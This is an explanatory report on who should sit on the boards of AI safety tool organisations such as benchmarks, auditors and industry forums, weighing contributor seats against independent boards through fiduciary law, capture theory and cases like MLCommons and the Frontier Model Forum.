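# Who should sit on the boards of AI safety tools and organisations

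## What a board seat is, and who asks for one

A governing board is the group of people with final legal authority over an organisation. They approve its budget, appoint and dismiss its chief executive and set its main policies. Companies, charities, universities and trade associations have governing boards, and so do the organisations behind AI safety tools. These tools are shared products that people use to test, monitor or filter AI systems or harmful content. A safety tool may be a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule), a model that detects abuse, a database of known terrorist videos or a register of AI incidents. The companies that supply such a tool with data, money, models and customers often hold or want seats on its board. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether these companies should have them.

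### What the board decides

Suppose a nonprofit runs a benchmark that sends a few thousand hazardous requests to every major chatbot and counts the unsafe answers. Someone has to choose which hazards to test, presumably including weapons and self-harm but perhaps not fraud or flattery. Someone also has to set the threshold for failure, since a model that answers 4% of the requests unsafely would pass if the limit were 5% but fail if it were 3%. Other decisions are whether to publish a named score for each company, a broad grade or only an industry average, and who can see the data, since a company that sees the questions in advance can train its model on them. Someone also has to hire the person who runs the benchmark.

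Staff make most of these choices from day to day, under the board's authority. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the board of directors at an AI company as the body that sets strategic priorities, is responsible for risk oversight and can replace senior executives. It adds that many directors work part-time and depend on what management tells them. Board members therefore have considerable power over the people making the decisions, but often have limited knowledge of what those people are doing.

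### Directors, observers and advisers

A director can vote and owes the organisation legal duties, while an observer may attend board meetings and speak but cannot vote. In American start-ups, according to *The Board Whisperers* (Packin and Alon-Beck, 2024), an investor appoints an observer to follow the board's business, read its papers and argue the investor's case, under terms set by a contract. In a January 2024 survey by the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body, 82% of participating investors used observers. Packin and Alon-Beck's examples that spring included the non-voting seat that Microsoft had taken at OpenAI.

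Observers don't have most of a director's duties, so they avoid much of the liability. According to the law firm Troutman (2019), a US federal appeals court held in 2019, by two to one, that a non-voting observer was neither a director nor a person doing a similar job. The case concerned securities law, so it does not settle every question about observers. English law is stricter. Packin and Alon-Beck point out that a person whose instructions the directors habitually follow can count there as a "shadow director" and take on many of a director's duties.

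An advisory committee is further removed from decisions, since the board may ignore its advice. Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had an ethics board of this kind. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting the ethics board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. But you can't reliably tell from a body's name how much power it has. Meta's Oversight Board is also outside the company, yet it can overrule decisions about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram, because Meta agreed to be bound by its rulings. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other AI ethics board with that power.

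A voting director whose salary comes from elsewhere traditionally owes the organisation "complete, undivided loyalty", as the Minnesota Attorney General's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors of Charitable Organizations* puts it. In *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*, Aprill and Horwitz (2025) consider harder cases, including directors who hold a seat because they belong to some group or because another organisation appointed them. They conclude that the duty is the same however a person came to the board. A director must act in good faith, in a way the director reasonably believes to serve the charity's interests in light of its purposes. A charity's founding documents may adjust this duty but cannot abolish it.

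Their clearest example is a student who sits on a university's board. The student may offer the students' point of view, but is not doing the job if they vote as the students' delegate. The same reasoning applies to an AI company's head of policy who sits on the board of a benchmark. This director is welcome to use what they have learned at work, but is not supposed to take the employer's wishes into account.

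The rules against divided loyalty are weakly enforced. State attorneys general, who enforce directors' duties in the United States, may lack the resources to do so, and Aprill and Horwitz observe that they mostly pursue self-dealing, which is far easier to identify and prosecute than divided loyalty. Compliance is therefore mainly up to the directors with divided loyalties and the people who appointed them.

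### Kinds of body

The organisations in question do quite different work, and a company's seat means something different in each.

| Kind of body | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Industry forum | Lets companies pool safety research and compare practices | Frontier Model Forum |
| Benchmark consortium | Builds and runs shared tests | MLCommons |
| Shared database | Stores digital fingerprints ("hashes") of known harmful content, so that platforms can spot copies | GIFCT, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism |
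| Open-source tool maker | Gives away safety software | ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools |
| Evaluator or auditor | Checks a company's models or practices from outside | METR, which tests models; AVERI, a research institute, works on how audits should run |
| Company safety committee | Oversees safety from inside a company | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |

An organisation that makes free software does not judge companies, and a platform that dislikes the software can ignore it or rewrite it. A company on that organisation's board may steer the work towards its own needs, but this is a modest worry. An auditor does judge named companies, so a company that sits on its auditor's board is helping to run its own examiner. Databases fall in between. They do not grade the platforms that use them, but a decision about what to include can get an outsider's video removed from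 many platforms.

The law also differs. Aprill and Horwitz write about charities, but the Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and similar bodies. A trade association may properly serve the common interests of its members. Its directors still owe loyalty to the organisation, but the organisation's purposes and the members' wishes are much closer than they would be in a charity.

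### Who asks for a seat

Data providers supply the data the tool depends on, such as hashes from a platform, records from a hospital or conversation logs from an AI company. Commercial partners fund the tool, sell it, buy it or build on it. Tested companies are those whose models or products the tool tests. All three groups can say that the tool would be worse, or would not exist, without them.

Experts ask for a board seat on the grounds that they know how to do the work. Many of the people who understand how frontier models fail have worked for the companies that build them, so a board cannot always find experts without ties to those companies.

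Data subjects are the people whom the data describes, such as the person in a photograph, the patient in a record, or the user whose conversation ended up in a test set. They may never have heard of the organisation that holds their data. The wider public is also affected when a test misses something. Neither group gets a seat by default. American charity law gives beneficiaries no share in governance, and Aprill and Horwitz note that when students sue to make a university change what it does, courts routinely find that they have no standing to bring the case.

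Finally, a government may fund, buy and regulate the same tool. Putting its officials on the board also raises a question of loyalty. The US Vice President and Chief Justice sit by statute on the board of the Smithsonian, the national museum complex, and Aprill and Horwitz ask whether such members owe their duty to the institution, the government or the public purse.

One company can fill several of these roles. Representatives of member companies make up the Frontier Model Forum's operating board, according to its *Our mission*, and members' fees fund the Forum. Its *Membership* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of these except Amazon and Microsoft have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. Each of those four therefore helps govern and fund one safety body and will soon be examined by another. This is not improper, because the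 Forum is not the auditor. But if one of them sat on the board of a benchmark that uses its data, scores its models and sells it a licence, it would be a data provider, tested company and commercial partner of the benchmark it helped govern.

### A poor score for a director's employer

The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales, where charity directors are called trustees. Its *Let’s talk about conflicts of interest in charities* (2026) defines a conflict of interest as any situation in which a trustee's personal interests, or loyalty to someone or something outside the charity, could influence a decision. Because the influence need only be possible, a trustee can have a conflict without having done anything wrong. The official guidance, *Managing conflicts of interest in a charity* (2020), separates financial conflicts from conflicts of loyalty. Its examples of conflicts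 of loyalty include decisions that involve a trustee's employer or the organisation that appointed the trustee.

In the benchmark example, the staff have finished a round of tests, and the worst score belongs to a new model from a company whose head of safety sits on the board. The staff want to publish on Monday, but the director asks for a month to recheck the questions.

The director knows this model better than anyone else in the room and may have spotted a real mistake in the questions, or may be influenced by the employer's launch in two weeks. The other directors cannot tell which, and the director may not be able to either. Aprill and Horwitz remark that stepping aside voluntarily takes a degree of self-knowledge that it may not be realistic to expect, so the minimum rules in *Managing conflicts of interest in a charity* do not rely on it. The conflicted trustee leaves the discussion,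 does not vote and does not count towards the quorum, the number of members who must be present for a decision to be valid. This is called recusal, and its drawback is that the discussion loses the person best able to explain any fault in the questions.

Recusal works when only one director has a conflict of interest. But suppose five of nine directors work for companies in the ranking, and the board must decide whether to publish named scores. All five should recuse themselves, and if the quorum is five, the remaining four cannot decide anything. Under the guidance, a conflicted majority is a serious case that calls for more drastic remedies: changing the plan, asking people to resign, or bringing in trustees with no stake.

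Capture is a gradual shift in a body's decisions towards the interests of those it is meant to judge or serve impartially. One delayed score would not amount to capture. It would look much more like capture if a benchmark organisation began giving its board members' companies early notice of results, then dropped the hazards on which those companies did badly, then replaced an abrasive chief executive with a tactful one, even if each step had a respectable reason. Capture is therefore hard to prove from the minutes of any single meeting.

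Outsiders can examine an AI developer's non-public information without a board seat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. It also reports that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the examination and the publication of its results.

### The White House Accord and its deadline

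Until recently most of this concerned a few small nonprofits. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them again, and an independent committee of its board to receive all the reports and see that problems get fixed.

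The accord had no dates until December, when Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to have one meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

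Six of the most powerful companies in the field are therefore choosing their own auditors, within weeks, when Brundage and colleagues described auditing standards as nascent in January. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient firm. Under their proposals, the full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders might see only a summary or a redacted version. The auditor's board therefore matters a great deal, and so does the company's own, because its committee may be among the few readers of the full report. The committee's members may be independent of management, but as directors they still owe their loyalty to the company.

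### Four views

There are four main views on who should sit on these boards. Some people favour contributor seats, which are voting seats that data providers, commercial partners or funders hold because of what they contribute. They argue that these seats keep contributors' knowledge on the board and the data available. Others would exclude every company with a stake and fill the board with independent directors, who have no material financial or employment tie to the companies that the board's decisions affect. A third group is less concerned with which companies have seats than with who is missing, and would give seats to data subjects and the public. A fourth group proposes a compromise that would let interested parties attend, speak and advise, but not vote.

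Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether experts with a stake in the outcome make better decisions because they know more, or worse ones because of that stake. The second is whether a board seat gives a company any influence beyond what its money, data and access would give it anyway. The third is which rules protect a board's independence when companies share it with independent directors. Possible rules include recusal and a double majority, under which a decision needs the support of most of the whole board and most of its independent directors.

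## The case for giving data providers and partners a vote

People who favour contributor seats mostly accept that companies will act in their own interests. They think the risk is worth taking because a safety tool needs the companies' knowledge, data and cooperation.

### Knowing where the data misleads

A data provider knows how its data came about. Suppose a chatbot company gives a benchmark 10,000 conversations in which users mentioned self-harm. The company selected them with a filter that is good at spotting explicit wording but often misses teenage slang. A benchmark built from these conversations would mostly test whether models can handle the obvious cases. The benchmark's staff could study the files without noticing this, because the conversations the filter missed aren't in them, but an engineer who had worked on the filter could tell them.

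OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* makes a broader version of this argument. The company says it joins standards bodies to turn the lessons of building frontier models into practices that governments, other companies and independent assessors can use.

The engineer could explain the filter as a guest, so none of this clearly requires a vote. Supporters can reply that staff only invite a guest when they already suspect a problem, while a director reads all the board's papers and may notice that a budget or launch plan is based on a misreading of the data. A director also has a legal duty of loyalty to the organisation, which a guest does not.

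The value of giving partners a vote depends on whom the companies send. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, four of whom have titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. These four can presumably find the right engineer to consult, but they are unlikely to have that engineer's expertise themselves. MLCommons is a better example of what partners can bring to a board. MLCommons' *Leadership* lists a deep-learning architect at Nvidia and a research scientist at Meta among its directors.

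### Access that nobody else has

AI companies hold material that outsiders can't get, such as unreleased models, logs of attempted misuse and records of attacks on their own systems. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share some of it. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards); threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model; and worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. A company that shares its product's weaknesses with rivals has to trust whoever stores the details and passes them on. Supporters of contributor seats think companies will trust an organisation more readily if they help to run it.

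The Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against online child sexual abuse, grew out of a similar need for trust. By its own account, it began as a group of volunteers who ran safety teams at different tech companies and met off the record at the end of the working day. They would probably have been less frank if a regulator or campaigner had been present.

But a board seat does not guarantee access. MLCommons runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. On the results page for the French version, it listed three systems, made by xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that qualified for testing but had no published grade because their makers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. Of the three companies, only Nvidia had an employee on the MLCommons board. This is only one model in one language, so it doesn't prove much, but the seat evidently did not commit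 Nvidia to taking part.

### Adopting what one helped to decide

Most safety tools are voluntary, so they only work if companies adopt them. Supporters argue that companies are more willing to follow rules they helped write, and that such rules are more likely to be workable. For example, an outside board might require developers to keep every refused request for a year, without knowing that some developers delete these records after a month to protect users' privacy. A director from one of those companies could point this out before the vote.

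Philip Dawson, who works for the AI insurer Armilla, argues in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (2026) that model makers, their customers, assessors, regulators and insurers all need to accept the evidence an assessment produces, so nobody can design an assessment in isolation from that market. Dawson cites Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. It began in 1894 with support from fire insurers and gave buyers a practical sign that an electrical product met recognised safety expectations.

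The precedent helps the case for seats in a way Dawson doesn't spell out, because the fire insurers had a commercial stake in having fewer fires. Similarly, an insurer that relies on a lenient AI safety grade will pay more claims, and a hospital that buys a badly tested chatbot will have to deal with the consequences. So a commercial partner may want a stricter test than an independent director would think to ask for, while model developers have more reason to want an easy one.

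AILuminate has found users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on its results. In February 2026 MLCommons announced a programme that will let developers run practice and official tests before they release a model, and will condense the results into a risk label for buyers. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm are backing it. The last board roster, from December 2025, included employees of Google and Qualcomm, but no voting director from KPMG or Microsoft. Companies will evidently support a tool even without a vote on its board, at least if they expect to benefit from it.

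### Protection against misuse: Hansmann's theory

The last argument is that a vote protects companies against misuse of what they have handed over. Its best theoretical support comes from *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), in which Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, asks why different kinds of people own different kinds of firm. Investors own most large companies, but farmers own many dairies, partners own law firms and policyholders own mutual insurers.

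Hansmann calls everyone who deals with a firm a "patron", whether they supply it, work for it, lend to it or buy from it. Owners are the patrons who hold two rights: they control the firm, and they receive whatever it earns after paying its bills. All the other patrons have to rely on contracts. Contracts work badly when the firm has little competition, when patrons can't easily leave once they have committed themselves, or when the firm knows much more than they do. Ownership has costs of its own, since owners must supervise managers, bear risk and make decisions together. For each group that might own the firm, one can therefore add up:

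total cost = cost of ownership for that group + cost of contracting for every other group

Hansmann claims that ownership tends to end up with the group for which this total is lowest. For example, if farmers have only one grain store within reach, the store can underpay them at harvest. If the farmers own the store together, they gain nothing by underpaying themselves.

A data provider is in some ways worse placed than the farmers, who can at least sell next year's crop elsewhere. Once a company has handed over its chat logs and others have copied them, it can't get them back. A contract can forbid the misuses its lawyers foresaw. But suppose that five years later the benchmark organisation is short of money, and its chief executive proposes to license the logs to a start-up for a purpose nobody imagined when the parties signed. A provider with a director on the board will hear about the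 plan and can argue against it.

This protection is limited because a provider with one vote in nine cannot block a decision alone. It needs other contributors to vote the same way, and critics of these seats fear such a bloc. The theory also does not fully fit charities and trade associations, which have no owners in Hansmann's sense because nobody may take the surplus as profit, so a contributor seat gives a company only a share of control.

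Hansmann also warns that making decisions together is harder when the owners want different things. They take longer to agree, they form factions, and a majority can make decisions that benefit itself and harm the minority. This is one of Hansmann's main explanations for the success of investor ownership, since shareholders mostly want the same thing, a return on their money. Worker ownership does best where the workers have similar jobs, as partners in a law firm do, and farm cooperatives tend to stick to one crop or a few related ones.

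A safety tool's contributors may have conflicting interests. An incident register, for example, might have a hospital, a chatbot company and an insurer on its board. The hospital would want patients' details left out of published reports, the chatbot company would want product names left out, and the insurer would want as much of both as it could get. Each has a good claim to protection, but giving all three a vote could leave the register unable to settle its publication policy.

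### Boards that members run

The Frontier Model Forum avoids this problem by admitting only companies that resemble each other. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The annual report lists one director for each of the Forum's six members.

The Frontier Model Forum's founders also promised an advisory board in 2023. A 2024 version of its website still said that a "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society would inform the Forum's work. By September 2026 the Forum had removed that sentence, and the annual report does not mention an advisory board.

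The Forum has produced a fair amount on a small budget. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Besides the information-sharing agreement, it has published a series of papers on how companies should set danger thresholds, test for them and respond. It also supports the AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million from four of the Forum's members and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses.

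That is a useful test, and companies probably helped to produce it sooner than a government would have. It's harder to tell whether the information-sharing agreement has achieved much, since the annual report doesn't give the number of warnings members have exchanged. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. One of the fund's aims is to make independent evaluations of AI models possible, yet the makers of those models hold every seat on the Forum's board, and the philanthropists who helped to pay for the fund hold none.

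The Tech Coalition had the same structure when it announced its 2023 board. All eleven directors came from its thirty-three member companies. Verizon chaired the board, and Meta, Apple, Google, TikTok and Roblox also had seats. Later that year the Coalition launched Lantern, a programme through which companies alert each other to accounts that break their child-safety rules. If companies had needed an outside board to approve each alert, they might well have shared less, or shared later.

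MLCommons has a more mixed membership. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware, which it still runs. In December 2025, seven of its nine directors worked for companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Graphcore and Myrtle.ai. The other two were a Harvard professor and the head of MLPerf. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which gives the AILuminate grades, includes models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft's employee was listed as a board adviser, not a director. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, is an engineer at Google.

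The members elect directors to two-year terms. In *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*, Kanter (2024) announced that all four sitting directors had been re-elected, one to a seat for academics, one to a seat for small organisations and two, employees of Nvidia and Intel, to general seats. Those terms run out in 2026, so the board may have changed since December. Kanter explained before the 2021 election that people usually count as members because their employer is one. That year MLCommons (2021) announced that one Intel engineer would replace another "as a representative of Intel Corporation", an awkward phrase given that a director owes a duty of loyalty to the organisation on whose board they sit.

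Voting rights depend on the type of membership. MLCommons' *Get Involved* listed membership dues, which were to rise in June 2025. Organisations that pay dues also pay a joining fee of the same amount.

| Type of member | Annual dues | Vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more staff | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 staff | $18,000 | Yes |
| Academic | Free | Yes |
| Nonprofit or government body with 500 or more staff | $90,000 | No |
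| Nonprofit or government body with 10 to 499 staff | $18,000 | No |

A children's charity with 50 staff would therefore pay as much as a chatbot start-up of the same size, but only the start-up could vote. Supporters of contributor seats would struggle to defend this on their own principles, because a charity that runs a helpline may know more about self-harm than any chip company and may also have data to contribute.

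### Appia and the price of a seat

The newest of these bodies is the Appia Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared technology projects, launched it on 17 June 2026. Appia will write detailed criteria for checking whether an AI system meets the standards and laws that apply to it. Linux Foundation (2026) names thirteen initial members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make models, and Siemens, Ericsson and Mastercard, which use them. Nemko, which tests and certifies products, and Armilla are also members.

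Appia has three levels of membership, called Steering, General and Contributor. Its Steering Committee will decide, among other things, whether Appia should develop or own certification schemes. According to the Appia Foundation's home page, general members shape the direction of all the work, while contributing members join particular parts of it. Neither the home page nor the launch announcement has a price list or rules for choosing the committee, so it is unclear from them whether paying a fee gets a member a seat on it.

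It would be normal for Appia to tie governance rights to membership level. Appia belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation. The charter of another Joint Development Foundation project lets Steering members join the Steering Committee but limits General members to the working groups. The UXL Foundation, which has the same host, charges $20,000 a year for Steering membership and $5,000 for General membership, on top of Linux Foundation dues, although it fills places on its committee by election. The Agentic AI Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, which OpenAI helped to found, offers a $200,000 Gold membership that lets a company nominate a candidate for a shared seat on the governing board.

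Appia's members were still drafting the first specifications when it launched, so there is little output to judge. Appia tells prospective members on its home page that joining early is "the chance to influence the criteria while they are still taking form". Standards bodies do offer members this influence, and the critics worry about it.

### Voting on one's own test

The most obvious objection is that members vote on how to measure themselves. Google and Meta employees help govern the organisation that grades their companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum has published a proposal on which results of biological safety tests companies should release to the public, share only with trusted experts or keep private. The proposal reflects the preliminary thinking of the companies that would release the results.

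Members reply that the work happens in the open and that the board doesn't write the questions. Joining the MLCommons working group that develops AILuminate doesn't require membership. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the group included researchers from Stanford, Columbia and Eindhoven and representatives of civil society, as well as engineers from Google, Intel, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists more than eighty affiliations for the benchmark's contributors, including RAND, ETH Zurich and the European Commission's AI Office. With so many outsiders involved, a company would struggle to add, unnoticed, a question that favoured its own model.

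The grades fit this reply reasonably well, because they don't suggest that the test was rigged for Google. Mattson, the Google engineer, won the election to chair the safety working group in 2024. In the first English results, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got "Good", while Google's smaller Gemma 2 and two Claude models from Anthropic, which had no director, got "Very Good".

The main danger is lenient grading for every company, rather than favouritism between them. On a speed test like MLPerf, competitors police each other, because Intel loses if Nvidia gets away with a trick. But every model can get a safety grade of "Very Good" at once. The companies being graded therefore all gain from a low pass mark, a narrow list of hazards or a generous right to opt out, and their rivalry gives them no reason to object.

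The scope of the first AILuminate test shows how much can depend on such choices. It covers malicious or vulnerable users with little or moderate knowledge, so it leaves out skilled attackers. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models scored "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in standard use, but that models' defences weaken under deliberate attack. Starting with ordinary users may have been a sensible way to finish a first version. It was also convenient for the companies, and an open working group can't prove which reason mattered more.

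Appia's working groups are open to all its members but not to outsiders. Nemko Digital says that the criteria members write in the coming months will shape the field for years, and it will presumably sell assessments based on them. Dawson says that no single company, institution, government or sector should own the criteria, and Appia promises to publish its specifications. But none of Appia's thirteen initial members is a university, a government or a civil-society group. It plans an advisory board for such organisations, as the Frontier Model Forum once did.

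Hansmann's theory helps the members' case less here than it did on misuse. His sum counts only people who deal with the organisation, so it leaves out a teenager who talks to a badly tested chatbot, or a patient whose records are in the test data. Hansmann also offered an explanation for why some organisations have no owners. When the people who pay for something can't judge what they are getting, as when a donor pays for famine relief abroad, any owner could quietly cut the quality and keep the savings, so a nonprofit that nobody owns is safer. Someone who relies on a safety grade is in much the same position, because they can't rerun the test. This is a serious problem for a benchmark whose label is meant to reassure outsiders, but a minor one for the Tech Coalition, whose members mainly use its services themselves.

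## The case for keeping companies with a stake off the board

Buyers can't rerun a safety test, so they have to trust whoever ran it. Those who would keep companies with a stake off the board argue that an auditor or a benchmark therefore has little to offer except its credibility, and that giving a company it tests a board seat reduces that credibility even if the company never interferes.

### What suspicion costs

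Suppose a tester examines 100 models, of which 30 are unsafe. It passes all 70 safe models and, by mistake, 3 unsafe ones. A buyer who picks a model that passed has a 3 in 73 chance, or about 4%, of getting an unsafe one. Now suppose the companies that make the models sit on the tester's board, and the buyer suspects them of talking the staff out of a third of the 27 failing grades. If the buyer is right, 9 more unsafe models passed, and the risk is 12 in 82, or about 15%. The companies may have done nothing wrong, but the buyer can't tell, so a pass is worth less to everyone, including the makers of the 70 safe models.

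Outsiders have extra reason to believe a bad grade for a company on the board, because the company had no motive to invent it. This makes AILuminate somewhat more credible, since it graded Google's main model below two of Anthropic's. But outsiders have most reason to doubt good grades for companies on the board and bad grades for their rivals.

METR tells its staff to write down the full details of any conflict of interest they have, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman, a researcher sceptical of METR and similar groups, quotes this policy in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He asks how people would react to the same arrangements in the oil industry, with charities tied to BP and Shell paying for inspectors called "Cleaner Futures".

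A company could abuse this test by claiming to distrust every critic, which is presumably why METR's version refers to a reasonable person. Excluding companies can also reduce trust in a board. Engineers would have little faith in a benchmark if none of its nine directors had ever trained a model.

### Influence without bad faith

A director can shift an organisation's decisions without doing anything dishonest. Suppose a benchmark's board meets four times a year, for two hours each time. The director from a chatbot company suggests starting with tests for cyberattacks, which the company's own team has studied for years. The board runs out of time to discuss tests for flattery and postpones them to the next meeting, where the same thing happens. A year later the benchmark still doesn't test for flattery, although nobody voted against it.

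A board is less likely to notice an assumption that most of its directors share. If most of them build chatbots, they may take it for granted that a tester should examine one conversation at a time, because their own teams do. But some users talk to the same chatbot every night for months, and a test of single conversations could miss what happens to them.

Directors also get to know each other. An independent director who has worked well with a colleague for three years may find it awkward to insist on publishing a failing grade in the week that colleague's company launches a product. Evaluators who repeatedly return to the same company face a similar problem, which is why *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating them. Recusal would keep the colleague from voting on the grade, but it wouldn't remove the awkwardness. It would help even less with the agenda or the shared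 assumptions, since no single company's interests are obviously at stake there.

*Governance in Industry Associations*, an essay against selling board seats to corporate members, points out that an employer can also pressure a director directly by telling them what to argue for, and that the director will find it hard to refuse if their job may depend on it. The essay also objects that when a member company appoints a director, the chair can't choose someone with the skills the board lacks, or easily replace someone who is bad at the job. It adds that if a board can't work with more than twelve people, an association that promises a seat to each top-tier member has to stop recruiting such members at twelve. The essay recommends letting paying members propose candidates through a nominating committee but leaving the choice to the board.

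### Capture theory

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain the regulation that governs them and that it mainly serves their interests. This happens because a few companies each have a lot at stake, while each member of the public has only a little. For example, suppose a strict safety test would cost five companies $20 million each and would be worth $4 to each of 50 million users. The users would gain $200 million, twice what the companies would lose. But no user will spend a day reading a consultation paper for $4, while each company will pay a team to do it to avoid a $20 million cost.

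One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Captured bodies can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient, when the strictness falls on newcomers. The large companies on a benchmark's board might support a test that costs $500,000 to take, because they can afford it and a start-up can't.

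Stigler was writing about governments, which can forbid a company to trade. A benchmark can't do that, so companies have less to gain from capturing one, at least until buyers or regulators start to rely on its grades. Capture also isn't inevitable. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large ones opposed it.

Later writers described capture that doesn't depend on such deliberate self-interest. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak suggested that bank regulators had come to see the world much as bankers did because regulators are more easily persuaded by people they regard as similar to themselves, people of higher status and people they know. Wendy Wagner, also a law professor, described "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Companies can gain control of a decision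 by supplying so much technical material that hardly anyone else can keep up. Part-time directors who receive 300 pages two days before a meeting are easily captured this way.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande applied these ideas to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence AI policy in the United States. The table lists the channels the experts named most often. The study covers government policy, so this report adds the last column to extend the list to boards.

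| Channel | Experts who named it | Does a board seat open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Yes. Directors help decide what the board discusses |
| Advocacy | 13 | Partly. A director can argue the company's case at every meeting, but the company can also lobby from outside |
| Academic capture | 10 | No. Companies influence researchers mainly through grants, jobs and access |
| Information management | 9 | Partly. A director can choose what to tell the board, but so can an outside supplier of data |
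| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Yes. Other directors may defer to a well-known engineer from a leading company |
| Media capture | 7 | No |

These numbers count the experts who named each channel, which is a poor guide to how powerful the channel is. Still, agenda-setting is the channel they named most often and the one a board seat opens most directly, which supports excluding companies with a stake. But excluding them would leave several other channels open.

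*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that AI companies capture evaluators even when they have no directors on the evaluators' boards. It says evaluators should have a different culture from the AI companies, different friends and different career prospects, and that METR, Apollo Research (another evaluator) and the UK's AI Security Institute fail on all three counts. METR's chief executive, for instance, used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. One reader replied that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street, because expertise is rare, and that critics should point to bad decisions instead of inferring them from people's connections. The reader has a point, since the essay shows a lot of overlap between evaluators and companies but doesn't identify a finding that an evaluator softened because of it.

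### Who wants companies kept out, and how far

Under the simplest version of the proposal, AI companies can help pay for an evaluator, alongside governments and donors, but get no seats on its board, and the evaluator must be able to survive losing any one funder. Most organisations that have adopted something similar are evaluators.

More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that evaluate AI. The letter concerns outsiders who work inside AI companies to assess their risks. The signatories say that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that supply these evaluators, or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluators find.

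The Forum already had a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which dates from December 2025 according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce is a nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard's terms:

- **Access.** SecureBio asks for a model as close as possible to the version the company will release, and also for a version without safety filters. If it doesn't get enough access, it says so in its public report.
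- **Conflicts of interest.** No AI developer may exercise organisational or financial control over SecureBio's research or assessments. SecureBio discloses any funding for an assessment and never accepts money that depends on the result.
- **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing. Developers see the report early so that they can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it makes them look bad.

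SecureBio accepts some money from companies. It asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, and it has had a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which is partly company money. Its rule is against company control, but a company with one vote in nine doesn't control a board, so the rule would not obviously exclude it. The open letter's phrase "owned or governed by" is stronger, but a company could still argue that one director doesn't govern an organisation. Anyone who wants to keep companies off boards entirely would do better to ban seats explicitly.

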